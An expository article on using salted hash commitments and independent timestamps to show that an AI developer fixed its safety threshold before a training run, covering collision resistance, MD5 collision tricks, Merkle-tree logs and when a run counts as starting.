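# Hash commitments for proving that AI safety thresholds were fixed before a training run

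## Why it matters whether the threshold or the result came first

Companies that train the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, and many have promised in writing to pause work or add safeguards if the results cross some line. A hash commitment lets such a company fix the exact wording of that promise before it trains a model, while keeping the wording private until afterwards. The company publishes a short string computed from the text and discloses the text once the results are in, so anyone can check that the two match. In AI safety, this technique from cryptography could show outsiders that the company wrote the rule before it knew the result.

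Suppose a developer has just finished training a model. It gives the model a 200-question test on hazardous laboratory work, and the model gets 94 questions right, or 47%. In its public report, the developer gives the score, states that its threshold for extra safeguards is 50%, and concludes that it can release the model without them. Staff may have chosen 50% in March, a month before training began, or they may have chosen it in August, after seeing the 47% and discussing what level would really be worrying. The report would be the same in either case, so nobody outside the company could tell which had happened.

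### What a threshold is supposed to do

The 50% would normally appear in a frontier safety policy, a document in which an AI company describes how it will test its models for severe risks and respond to any it finds. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones of the day. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions under which the company would halt development.

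AI safety thresholds mostly take an if-then form. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts it this way: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." In the primer's main example, X is the ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires that users reliably fail to get such advice from the model and that terrorists be very unlikely to obtain a copy of it. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

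The primer also explains why the if-then form appeals to people who disagree about AI. Those who expect dangerous models soon get a promise of protection, while those who expect them late or never can sign up because they expect to do little beyond running the tests. This bargain depends on nobody changing the "if" condition after the parties agree to it.

OpenAI's policy is an example of what a company may have to do when a model reaches a threshold. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. In August 2026, early tests of Astra, then unreleased, led OpenAI to conclude that it could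 not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Safety thresholds sometimes restrict developers' work, which is expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research from the tighter standards. A developer whose model scores 47% therefore has a strong commercial reason to prefer a threshold of 50% to one of 45%.

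California's Senate Bill 53, which METR excerpts, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. Neither provision alone specifies when the developer must choose a number, and a developer that writes a tier after testing can easily choose one that the model has not reached.

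The newest proposals leave the same gap for now. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor their models. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect. Rival developers that agree to such a limit will want to know whether anyone chose the number after finishing a model.

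### Training runs and evaluations

Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of documents. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, such as writing a working program, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Each continuous stage of either kind is a training run. Early regulation covered models based on the computing power used in pretraining, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning has since become relatively more important.

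A claim that a threshold came "before training" is incomplete unless it names the training run. Suppose the invented developer fixed its 50% threshold after pretraining but before a long reinforcement-learning run. It could already have tested the pretrained model, seen a score of 38%, and made a fair guess at the final score.

Developers increasingly make safety decisions run by run. Help Net Security reported that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and tested at smaller scale. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such frontier run.

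Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, and for dangerous capabilities they are nearly always indirect. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes measuring a model on proxy tasks, which give evidence about how close it is to a level of capability that could unlock severe harm. For example, answering questions about laboratory work is a proxy for helping someone do it. The Carnegie Endowment primer adds that most such tests are deliberately easier than the feared task, so that a poor score is reassuring. Developers may also leave a safety buffer by acting while the model still seems some way from dangerous, partly because they cannot test continuously.

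The hypothetical developer's 50% threshold depends on at least two judgements: how much real-world help a score of 50% on this test represents, and how much room to leave for error. Reasonable people could defend a threshold of 40% or 60% instead.

Nor does the number mean much by itself. It needs the rest of the decision rule, the full instruction that turns results into an action: which test, how to score it, who judges, what follows. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give a real case. OpenAI tested its o3 model on an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols, and had it pick a single correct answer from the options. The model scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran o3 in the harder format that it recommends, in which the model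 must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44%. The question sets differed slightly, but a 50% threshold would have fallen between the two scores. (OpenAI's format produced the higher number, so this was no trick to duck under a line.)

### Why a threshold chosen afterwards constrains nobody

A threshold constrains a developer only if some possible result would have forced it to act. If staff fixed the threshold at 50% in March, any score of 100 or more out of 200 would have done so. If they chose it in August, after seeing the score, there may be no such result, because they could set the threshold just above whatever the score was. For example, they could choose 50% after a score of 47%, or 60% after a score of 56%.

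The order also changes how much an outsider can learn from a "below threshold" report. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model has a 90% chance of scoring under 50% and a dangerous model has a 10% chance. If the developer set the threshold at 50% before the run, a "below threshold" report is nine times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, which is decent evidence that the model is safe. If the developer always sets the threshold just above the score, every model is reported as below threshold, so the report gives no evidence of safety.

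Suppose an outsider thinks the March story and the August story are equally likely. The chance that they read "below threshold" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95 for a safe model and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 for a dangerous one. The ratio between these chances drops from 9 to about 1.7. A developer that did fix its threshold in March loses most of the credit for it because it cannot prove the date.

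The 47% result is still informative, and a virologist who knew the test well could judge it herself. Most readers can't, and developers give them little help. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, companies usually do not explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. Without that explanation, readers have little to go on except the threshold.

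None of this requires anyone to cheat. At the August meeting, one honest participant might point out that answers to several questions are on the web, so the 47% probably overstates the model's ability. Another might suggest setting the threshold at the level of human specialists, who average about 50%. Both may be right. But at 30% nobody would have called the meeting, and at 56% the same people would have looked much harder for flaws in the test, or for a more distinguished group of specialists to compare with. Because the score affects how hard they look, it also affects where they set the threshold.

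*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that experts should agree on thresholds while they design a test, not after the results arrive. It says that disagreement at the design stage is far less of a problem than a dispute over the final assessment.

A developer may have good reason to wait before setting a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company chose not to fix thresholds in advance for some capabilities that might prove serious because it did not yet know where the thresholds should lie. It planned to keep assessing the risks and to set the levels in a later version. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. A developer can openly take this position, but it cannot then offer the later threshold as proof that it had committed itself in advance.

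Public, dated policies give some evidence of which came first. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023 to version 3.4, so a reader can see what the company had promised at a given time. But most policies describe thresholds in words, and METR treats xAI and Magic, which rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, as exceptions. A figure like "50% on this test, scored this way" may instead be in an internal test plan that outsiders see only alongside the results, if at all.

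### Preregistration and the scheme in outline

Other fields with this problem generally use preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses, methods and decision rules before they know the results. Readers can then compare the plan with the finished report and see what changed.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, and cites preregistration in the social sciences as a precedent for AI. The standard asks developers to state what findings would falsify their conclusions and whether they preregistered those conditions. Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the standard and found that none concretely specified falsification conditions, though all three reports came out before the standard did.

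Ordinary preregistration puts the plan on public view. A developer might want to hide its threshold for a time because the details could help someone misuse a model or could tip off competitors, two concerns for which the safety commitments that sixteen companies made in Seoul in 2024 allow exceptions to public transparency, as Belfield (2025) notes in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*

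A hash commitment separates fixing the plan from showing it. The scheme has four steps:

1. The developer writes down the whole decision rule. In the invented case: if the model answers at least 100 of the 200 questions correctly, on this version of the test and under this scoring, the developer will not release it without the listed safeguards.
2. The developer adds a salt, a long random string that it keeps secret, and puts salt and text through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string that nobody can feasibly work back from. That string is the digest. The developer publishes it, and an independent body records the date.
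3. The developer carries out the training run that the rule names, and tests the model.
4. The developer reveals the salt and the text. Anyone can put them through the same function and see whether the published digest comes out.

The checker may be a professional auditor or any member of the public with a laptop. The independent body keeps the record of the developer's announcements because a developer that controlled this record could backdate a digest as easily as a threshold. The body only needs to see the digest, not the text.

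If the hypothetical developer had used a hash commitment, it would have published a digest in March and the text it was computed from in August. A checker who hashed the text and got the same digest could conclude that the developer wrote down 50% before the model was scored. This conclusion requires that the dates of the digest and the run are accurate, and that the developer had no other digest, for a different threshold, that it could have revealed instead.

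## How a salted hash fixes a threshold without disclosing it

In March, the invented developer publishes a single value:

c = H(salt, text)

Here H is the hash function, the text is the decision rule with its 50% threshold, and c is the commitment. A common choice for H is SHA-256, a US federal standard that turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.

Between March and August, nobody should be able to work out the 50% from c. Cryptographers call this hiding. In August, the developer should be unable to produce a text with a different threshold that also matches c, which they call binding.

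### Hiding and binding as games

Cryptographers define both properties as games and ask how often an attacker could win.

In the hiding game, the attacker is an outsider, such as a competitor. She writes two decision rules, which may be identical except that one has a threshold of 40% and the other 60%. The developer picks one by coin toss, commits to it using a fresh random salt, and gives her the commitment. She then has to say which rule it was. Blind guessing is right half the time, and the commitment is hiding if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better. Because she knows everything except the coin toss and the salt, a scheme that passes this test will also keep the threshold secret from a competitor who knows most of the document from the developer's earlier policies.

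Without a salt, she wins every time by hashing both of her rules and checking which digest equals c. Nobody can invert SHA-256, but that doesn't stop her, because she already has the two rules and only needs to hash them.

In the binding game, the developer is the attacker. It wins if it finds two pairs of salt and text, with different texts, that give the same commitment. It could then publish that commitment in March, wait for the score, and reveal whichever text suits it.

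Some files must share a digest, because there are 2^256 possible digests and no limit to the number of files. Two files that share a digest are called a collision. Binding depends on the hash function being collision-resistant, which means that nobody can feasibly find a collision.

Collision resistance is a stronger requirement than being hard to reverse. Someone trying to match an existing digest has a 1 in 2^256 chance with each attempt. A dishonest developer in March has not yet published a digest and can choose both texts and both salts, so it can hash each text with many different salts and look for any digest that appears in both sets.

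Suppose a hash function has only 65,536 possible digests. Finding a file with one particular digest would take about 65,536 attempts. But a developer that wants to be able to reveal either a 40% or a 60% threshold later can hash the 40% rule with 256 different salts and the 60% rule with another 256. That makes 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs, each with a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching, so the developer can expect about one match after 512 hashes.

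The work of finding two inputs with the same digest grows with the square root of the number of possible digests. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible digests, so the work is about 2^128 hashes, or 3.4 × 10^38. A billion computers, each computing a trillion hashes a second, would need roughly 11 billion years.

The salt does not contribute to binding. The developer chooses it and can change it as often as it likes. In the miniature example, this made cheating more convenient because the developer could leave the wording of both rules unchanged.

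### Guessing the threshold

The salt stops people from finding the threshold by hashing guesses. Without it, an attacker would have only 1,001 thresholds to try from 0 to 100% in steps of 0.1 percentage points. She may not know which test the rule uses or how the developer phrased it, but trying 300 tests and 300 wordings as well would still give only 1,001 × 300 × 300, or about 90 million, candidate texts. A laptop that computes ten million hashes a second would get through them all in about nine seconds.

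A real decision rule may run to several pages, and a guess fails if even one comma is wrong, so an outsider starting from nothing would find the text much harder to guess. But the people most interested in the number may already know a lot. Developers reuse language from earlier rules, and a former employee may have the whole draft except the final figure, in which case 1,001 attempts are enough. A journalist with a leaked document could also use an unsalted digest to confirm that the leak was genuine.

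A secret 256-bit salt makes this guessing infeasible. The salt has about 10^77 possible values, and the attacker has to try all of them with each candidate text. The billion computers from the earlier example would need more than 10^48 years to do this for a single candidate. Even the former employee, who knows every word of the text except the number, learns nothing useful from c.

Hiding the threshold requires more of SHA-256 than collision resistance. If a function appended the file's last character to a collision-resistant digest, collisions would be as hard to find as before, but every output would reveal that character. Cryptographers assume, but have not proved, that SHA-256 has no such leak and behaves, for practical purposes, like a random function.

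The salt also has to be unpredictable. Suppose an engineer generates it with a program that starts from the clock time in seconds. A salt generated in March would then have only about 2.7 million possible values, one for each second of the month, and a thousand laptops could test each one with all 90 million texts in under seven hours. Each commitment needs its own salt. If the developer uses one salt for several rules, revealing the first rule makes the salt public, and the other rules become guessable again.

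The salts used in password storage are not secret. A website stores a hash of each user's password next to that user's own salt, so a thief who steals the database gets both. The salts prevent her from hashing a list of common passwords once and checking every user's hash against the results, but they don't slow an attack on a single user's password. A public salt would protect a threshold just as badly, because an attacker could include it in each of her 90 million guesses and still finish in seconds.

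Hashmarking, a proposed way to test AI models for dangerous knowledge, also uses public salts, which suit it because the protocol depends on people being able to test guesses. Experts write questions on a topic such as bioterrorism and publish them with hashes of the correct answers, using each question as the salt for its answer. A developer can then hash its model's answers and count the matches, but the correct answers themselves aren't published. They need to be short and obscure, with only one correct form, such as the standard name of a chemical. Anyone could crack a yes-or-no question by hashing "yes" and "no". The proposal also uses a deliberately slow hash function, set to allow about one hash a minute on one core of an ordinary processor.

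Slow hashing would protect a threshold poorly. At one hash a minute, the former employee would need 17 hours to test her 1,001 candidates. Testing all 90 million would take 171 years on a single core, but less than a week on 10,000 rented cores. A developer making a commitment has no reason to let anyone test guesses before the reveal, so it can keep the salt secret and use an ordinary fast hash.

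### Joining the salt to the text

SHA-256 takes one string of bytes, so the developer has to combine the salt and the text into a single string. The obvious method, writing the text straight after the salt, lets a dishonest developer cheat without finding a collision.

Take a harder test, on which the developer expects a score of about 10%. It chooses a salt that ends in "1" and a text that begins with "5%". The same string then has a second reading:

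| Salt | Text | Joined string |
|---|---|---|
| …e07c1 | 5% correct or more: add safeguards | …e07c15% correct or more: add safeguards |
| …e07c | 15% correct or more: add safeguards | …e07c15% correct or more: add safeguards |

The bytes are identical, so any hash function gives the same digest. The salt looks random with or without its last character, so the developer can choose which threshold to reveal after seeing the model's score. If the model scores 9%, the developer can leave the last character off the salt and reveal a threshold of 15%, which the model has not reached. If the model scores 3%, the developer can reveal the stricter 5% threshold and look careful.

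The simplest remedy is a salt of fixed length. If the rules require a salt of exactly 32 bytes, a checker splits the string after byte 32 and rejects any other split. Alternatively, the developer can write the length of each part in front of it: the number 32, the salt, the number of bytes in the text, and the text. Moving the boundary would then change the numbers, and so the string. With either method, different pairs of salt and text always give different strings, so a developer must find a hash collision to win the binding game.

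When the developer publishes the digest in March, it also has to publish how it joined the two parts. If it waits until August, it can claim whichever method gives it the more convenient threshold.

### Canonical bytes

A similar problem affects the text itself, because a hash depends on a file's exact bytes, and the same words can be stored as different bytes. The same sentence saved as a Word document, a PDF and a plain text file gives three unrelated digests. Even in plain text, Windows programs traditionally end a line with two bytes and Unix programs with one. Straight and curly quotation marks have different bytes, and so do "≥" and ">=". Exporting the same document to PDF twice can give two different digests, because many programs write the export time into the file. In a structured data file, the same number can be written as "50" or "50.0", which changes the digest.

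If the formatting changes, an honest developer could reveal exactly the right words in August and the digests still wouldn't match. This doesn't help anyone forge a commitment, but once readers accept formatting as an excuse, a dishonest developer can use it too. A checker therefore has to treat any mismatch as a failed reveal.

The remedy is to choose one byte sequence, the canonical bytes, that everyone will hash. The developer should keep the exact file it hashed and later publish that file, not a copy of its contents on a web page. Plain text in a stated encoding is the safest format. It also helps to have a colleague recompute the digest on another computer before the developer publishes it, while mistakes can still be fixed.

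A hash depends on the exact bytes of a text, so even a perfect translation produces an unrelated digest. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, studied whether a small language model could be made to act on causal knowledge that it has but does not use, and hashed each threshold before collecting the data it would be applied to. The archived text is in Chinese, but the paper prints English translations. To check the hashes, a reader needs the Chinese originals, which Xun includes in the released audit log.

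### What happens when the hash function is broken

In November 2007, three cryptographers announced that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the winner of the next year's US presidential election. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007), in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, said that they would keep the prediction secret so as not to influence voters, and published its digest:

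3D515DEAD7AA16560ABA3E9DF05CBC80

They had computed this digest with MD5, a widely used hash function whose collision resistance other researchers had broken in 2004. They had prepared twelve PDF files that each named a different winner but all had the same digest. On their web page they list ten of the files, which name winners including Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton, and keep two hidden. After the election they could have revealed the correct file and thrown away the rest. They explained the trick on the same page because they wanted to persuade people to stop using MD5.

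The method works because MD5 processes a file block by block, updating an internal state after each block. If two files of equal length produce the same state partway through and are identical from then on, their digests match. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with any two beginnings and computes random-looking bytes to add to each so that the two states match. Stevens and colleagues put these bytes in a hidden image inside each PDF.

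They then combined the files in pairs, then combined those pairs, and so on until every file led to the same digest. Eight files took seven collisions. The announcement of the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize led them to add four more names, including Al Gore, which took only four more collisions and let them keep all their earlier work. Each of the eleven collisions took less than two days on one PlayStation 3 and a quad-core PC.

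Someone checking one of these files would have found nothing wrong. The digest matched, the PDF was valid, and even a search of its raw bytes turned up only one candidate's name.

The idea of combining many collisions in this way came from Kelsey and Kohno's *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack* (2005). Their attacker needs no list of possible outcomes. She publishes a digest first, writes the beginning of her "prediction" after the event, and then computes an ending that makes the whole file hash to the published digest. They concluded that a hash function vulnerable to collision attacks cannot, in general, be used to prove that someone knew a secret.

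A developer could rig a threshold by preparing 20 files with the same hash, one for each threshold from 5% to 100% in steps of five, and later revealing whichever suited it. This would take 19 collisions. At two days each, a 2007 games console and a PC could finish in 38 days. A secret salt would not prevent this, because the developer knows the salt and the method works whatever the files begin with.

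The developer would have to do this work before publishing the digest, however. If it published an MD5 digest in March without rigging it and wanted to change the threshold in August, it would need to find a new file that matched the existing digest, which is much harder and remains impractical even for MD5. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer rigged its MD5 digest, so an honest developer that uses MD5 loses much of the credit it could have had.

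People still use MD5 for this purpose. Xun's 2026 paper used it to fix the thresholds, the random seeds and the exact sentences to publish for each possible outcome. There is no sign of foul play. One main criterion required a value of 0.08 or less, the experiment gave 0.382, and Xun reported the failure in the words fixed beforehand. Anyone who had prepared convenient alternatives with the same digests would presumably have used one. Still, the digests alone can't rule out such alternatives, and SHA-256 would have been no harder to use.

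### How close anyone is to breaking SHA-256

SHA-256 scrambles each block of a file in 64 steps, and researchers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. *Practical Collision on SHA-512* (Li et al., 2025) lists practical collisions for 27 steps in 2011, 28 in 2013 and 31 in 2024. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) reached 35 steps in practice. A follow-up, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu et al., 2026), reduced the work for 36 steps to about 2^58 operations, which is within practical reach.

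Practical attacks gained four steps between 2011 and 2024 and have gained about five since, but the computation required climbs quickly. For 38 steps, the follow-up paper gives a complexity of 2^104.3. This is below the 2^128 of a plain search, so it counts as an attack, but nobody could carry it out. Going from 36 steps to 38 multiplies the computation by about 80 trillion, and another 26 steps remain after that. The 39 steps in the paper's title refer to SHA-512, a larger relative, and the method gives no effective attack on 39-step SHA-256.

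In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found two new cryptographic attacks, working largely on its own and at a cost of about $100,000 each. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes one attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future digital signature standard, and another on a version of the encryption standard AES with 7 of its 10 rounds. The AES attack improved on earlier ones by a factor of 200 to 800. Neither attack threatens systems in use. The Ukrainian site bin.ua's *Anthropic використала Claude для виявлення раніше невідомих криптографічних атак* adds that the model improved some analysis of SHA-1, an older hash function, but does not list SHA-256 among the targets where the model made progress.

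In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson (2026) doubts that such models will ever get much further against this family of algorithms, which includes hash functions. He praises the work but finds the AES attack unsurprising, and he suggests that Mythos's failure to find anything stronger may be the more significant result. One model's failure in mid-2026 is limited evidence about later models, but it is consistent with the large gap between 38 steps and 64.

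Commitments are also less vulnerable to future discoveries than most uses of cryptography. A dishonest developer must find a collision before it publishes the digest, so a collision attack invented in 2030 doesn't help a developer that published in 2026. The salt only has to protect the text until the reveal, perhaps a few months later, whereas encrypted medical records may have to stay secret for decades.

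The commitment has to bind an AI developer that may have an unreleased model better at cryptanalysis than anything its critics can use. A secret break of SHA-256 seems unlikely on present evidence, but the developer can easily address this concern by publishing two digests of the same bytes, one from SHA-256 and one from SHA3-256, a newer standard with a very different design. To cheat, it would then need two texts that collide under both functions at once.

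### Losing the salt

A developer that loses the salt can no longer open its commitment. It still has the text, but nobody can confirm that the text matches c without testing every possible salt. The same obstacle kept others from guessing the text.

If a developer says it has lost the salt, outsiders cannot tell whether the loss was accidental, because a developer with an embarrassing result could delete the salt deliberately. The only safe policy is to state in advance that a lost salt will be treated as a refusal to reveal, so that the developer has a strong reason to protect it.

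Backups remove most of the risk of losing the salt. The developer can put the salt at the top of the file that contains the rule, so that there is only one file to keep, and give sealed copies to an auditor or a law firm. Each extra copy makes a leak more likely, though. If only the salt leaks, the text is no better protected than it would be without one, and an attacker can start testing her 90 million guesses. A leak does not weaken binding, so the developer could still prove in August what it wrote in March.

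A more careful developer could use a standard technique called secret sharing to split the salt into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. No single holder could then leak the salt, and the developer could still rebuild it after losing two shares.

### Pedersen commitments

A salted hash hides the text only from attackers with limited computing power. Someone with unlimited power could try every salt with every candidate text and rule out the texts that never produce c. A Pedersen commitment prevents even this attack.

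The committer turns its secret into a number m, picks a random number r, and publishes

c = g^m × h^r

where g and h are fixed public numbers, and the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. A toy version uses g = 2, h = 8 and the prime 23. Committing to m = 5 with r = 4 gives 2^5 × 8^4 = 131,072, which leaves a remainder of 18. But m = 9 with r = 10 also leaves 18. In fact, every m from 0 to 10 gives 18 for exactly one r in the same range. Since c fits every possible secret equally well, no amount of computing can extract the real one.

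The same fact threatens binding, because alternative openings always exist. In the toy version they are easy to find, since anyone can see that 8 = 2^3. With suitable primes hundreds of digits long, binding relies on there being no known way for an ordinary computer to find the exponent that links h to g. A large quantum computer could find it, and so could a developer allowed to choose h, by picking the exponent first. No commitment scheme can withstand unlimited computing power in both games, because if c fits every text, a powerful enough committer can find the salt or random number that opens it to any of them.

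This exchange suits AI thresholds poorly. The developer plans to publish the text in August anyway, so it gains little from permanent secrecy, and outsiders worry more about the developer cheating than about a competitor reading the text early. A whole decision rule is also too long to serve as m, so the developer would have to hash it first, which makes binding depend on collision resistance again. Pedersen commitments become more attractive if the developer wants to prove something about a number without revealing it, for example that its threshold is no higher than 60%. Such proofs exist, but verifying them requires specialised software, whereas most computers can compute a SHA-256 digest with a single command.

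## Showing that the commitment came before the training run

A matching digest shows what the developer wrote but not when. The developer could have written the rule in August and backdated it to March. To rule this out, an outsider needs evidence that the digest existed by some time t and that the training run began after t.

The developer has to show that the digest existed by a certain date and that the training run started after that date. A timestamp is good evidence for the first claim because, like the postmark on an unopened letter, it shows that something is at least as old as the date it bears. The second claim needs evidence that the run is no older than a certain date, just as a photograph that shows today's newspaper cannot be older than today. A timestamp is poor evidence for this because a dishonest developer wants its run to look more recent than it is. Such a developer could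 train a model in February, keep the logs on a disk and send them to a timestamping service in April. The service would correctly certify that the logs existed in April, but the timestamp would not reveal that the run took place in February.

### Dates that the developer controls

The weakest evidence for the first claim is the modification date that a computer stores with each file. Anyone who controls the computer can change it, even by accident. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, a 2026 machine-learning paper, lists when its experimenters fixed each threshold. For one threshold, the only evidence was the file's modification date. Someone later added the outcome to the same file, which replaced the date, so nobody can now check the claim that the threshold came 4 hours and 52 minutes before the result.

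Many teams rely instead on Git, the standard software for tracking versions of files. Each saved version contains a hash of the one before it, so changing an old version changes the identifier of every later one. This protects the history only if somebody else has a copy. The owner of a private repository can rebuild the whole history with false dates in an afternoon, because Git accepts whatever date the user supplies.

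In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) report four preregistered studies of the software around language models. They say they froze the first plan at 06:53:11 UTC on 30 September 2026, but the freeze times for the first three studies are recorded only in their private repository. They acknowledge that readers can use the published hashes to check which file they froze, but not when. They registered the fourth plan with the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry that records its own dates.

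In one case in *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper on database queries, even the private history cannot show whether an experiment's plan came before its result, because both entered the repository in the same saved version.

GitHub provides better evidence because it logs when each batch of changes arrives. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes a protocol that its experimenters marked as final on their own machine on 13 October. They use 14 October, when it reached GitHub, as its external date. A developer's commitment should likewise count from when an outside party received it.

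### Dating the digest

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at Bellcore, worked out how an outside party can timestamp a document without having to be trusted completely. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) starts with a service that adds the time to a digest, signs the result and sends it back. The service doesn't need to keep records, but it could collude with a customer by signing a false time.

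Their remedy is to link each certificate to the one before it. Suppose the developer's digest is request number 500:

1. The service signs a certificate that contains the number 500, the time, the developer's identity and its digest. The certificate also contains the time, identity and digest from request 499, and a hash of that request's own link to earlier ones.
2. When request 501 arrives, the service tells the developer who sent it.
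3. In August, a sceptic asks customer 501 for her certificate, which should contain the developer's digest. He can then go on to customer 502, and so on for as long as he likes.

The service could backdate a digest to March only by inserting it into certificates that other customers have held since March. It cannot postdate one, because the certificate would need details of requests that nobody has made yet. The service could still cheat only by inventing a chain of fake customers long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. A reader therefore has to trust that some customers on the chain are genuine and have kept their certificates. The method also shows only that a digest was stamped between its neighbours on the chain, so the dates are imprecise if the service has few customers.

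Most timestamping today is simpler. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) sets out the internet standard RFC 3161, in which a timestamp authority acts as a trusted third party. The developer sends its digest and receives a token, a small signed file that contains the digest and the time. Anyone can check the signature offline. However, the reader has to trust the authority to keep accurate time, act honestly and protect its signing key, since a thief with the key could sign a token for any date. A developer can reduce this risk by getting tokens from several unrelated authorities.

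A transparency log adds a public record that the operator can't quietly rewrite. Rekor, run by the open-source project Sigstore, is a log of this kind. It combines its entries in a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value remains. With eight entries, d1 to d8, this value is

root = H(H(H(d1, d2), H(d3, d4)), H(H(d5, d6), H(d7, d8)))

If the developer's digest is d3, its inclusion proof consists of d4, H(d1, d2) and the combined hash of d5 to d8. A verifier hashes d3 with d4, combines the result with the other two values in turn, and checks whether the final hash matches the log's signed root. Each doubling of the log adds one value to the proof, so a log of 77 million entries needs only 27 values per proof.

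If the operator deletes or alters an entry, the log's root hash changes, and anyone who saved an earlier root can show that the log was changed. The reader has to trust that someone independent is monitoring the log and that the operator shows everyone the same version. RFC Editor's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a standard for logs of website certificates, lets anyone with a signed timestamp from a log demand an inclusion proof later.

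An inclusion proof shows an entry's position in the log, not its date. Rekor's first version also signed the time at which it added an entry, but Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that the current version leaves timestamping to a separate authority. The open-source tool falsify, which fixes an AI test's pass mark in advance, gets an RFC 3161 token and a Rekor proof. Its sample receipt shows that a file existed no later than 05:43:56 UTC on 23 August 2026. The program then prints a warning that this does not show the run happened after that time.

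OpenTimestamps anchors digests in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public chain to which a worldwide network of computers adds a block roughly every ten minutes. Its servers collect many digests, combine them in a Merkle tree and put the root into one Bitcoin transaction. The developer keeps the path from its digest to that root. A forger who wanted to backdate the digest would have to redo the computation behind the block and every later one, and overtake the rest of the network. The reader can rely on the timestamp without trusting the servers, as long as nobody has enough computing power to do this. Bitcoin's block timestamps can be wrong by an hour or two, which hardly matters if the run starts a month later.

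These methods are easy to use together. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, sealed the plan for a language-model experiment with an RFC 3161 timestamp and three OpenTimestamps commitments. A public registry can serve a similar purpose. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) describes registering file hashes with OSF at four points in October, under an embargo that has since ended. Readers can now check the released plan against the first registration, but the evidence for the timing of later follow-up work is in private records.

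### When a training run starts

A start date for the run is useful only if everyone agrees on what counts as the start. The scheme uses a working definition, not a legal or industry standard. A pretraining run starts with the first update to the model's randomly initialised weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A reinforcement-learning run starts when an existing model makes its first attempt at a training task. The first update would be too late a marker for reinforcement learning, because the developer has to score a batch of attempts before making an update and can already learn something about the model from those scores.

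The commitment should name the training stage and, for reinforcement learning, include a digest of the starting weights. It should also cover interruptions. A run that resumes from its own saved weights after a pause keeps its original start time. A developer that discards the work and begins again starts a new run, but it should disclose the abandoned one.

OpenAI's reinforcement-learning run in August 2026 shows why these details matter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described the company's "largest planned frontier RL run" as on hold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a large run the company had "previously paused" had restarted on 28 August. A restarted run had presumably begun before the pause, but a planned run may not have, and neither post gives the date of the first training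 step.

If OpenAI had timestamped a threshold on 20 August, the commitment would have come eight days before the run, provided no training had taken place before the hold. But if the run had begun in July, the commitment would have come during it, and OpenAI could still have said truthfully that it fixed the threshold before the run restarted. The smaller-scale work that continued during the hold could also have given OpenAI a fair idea of the large run's likely results.

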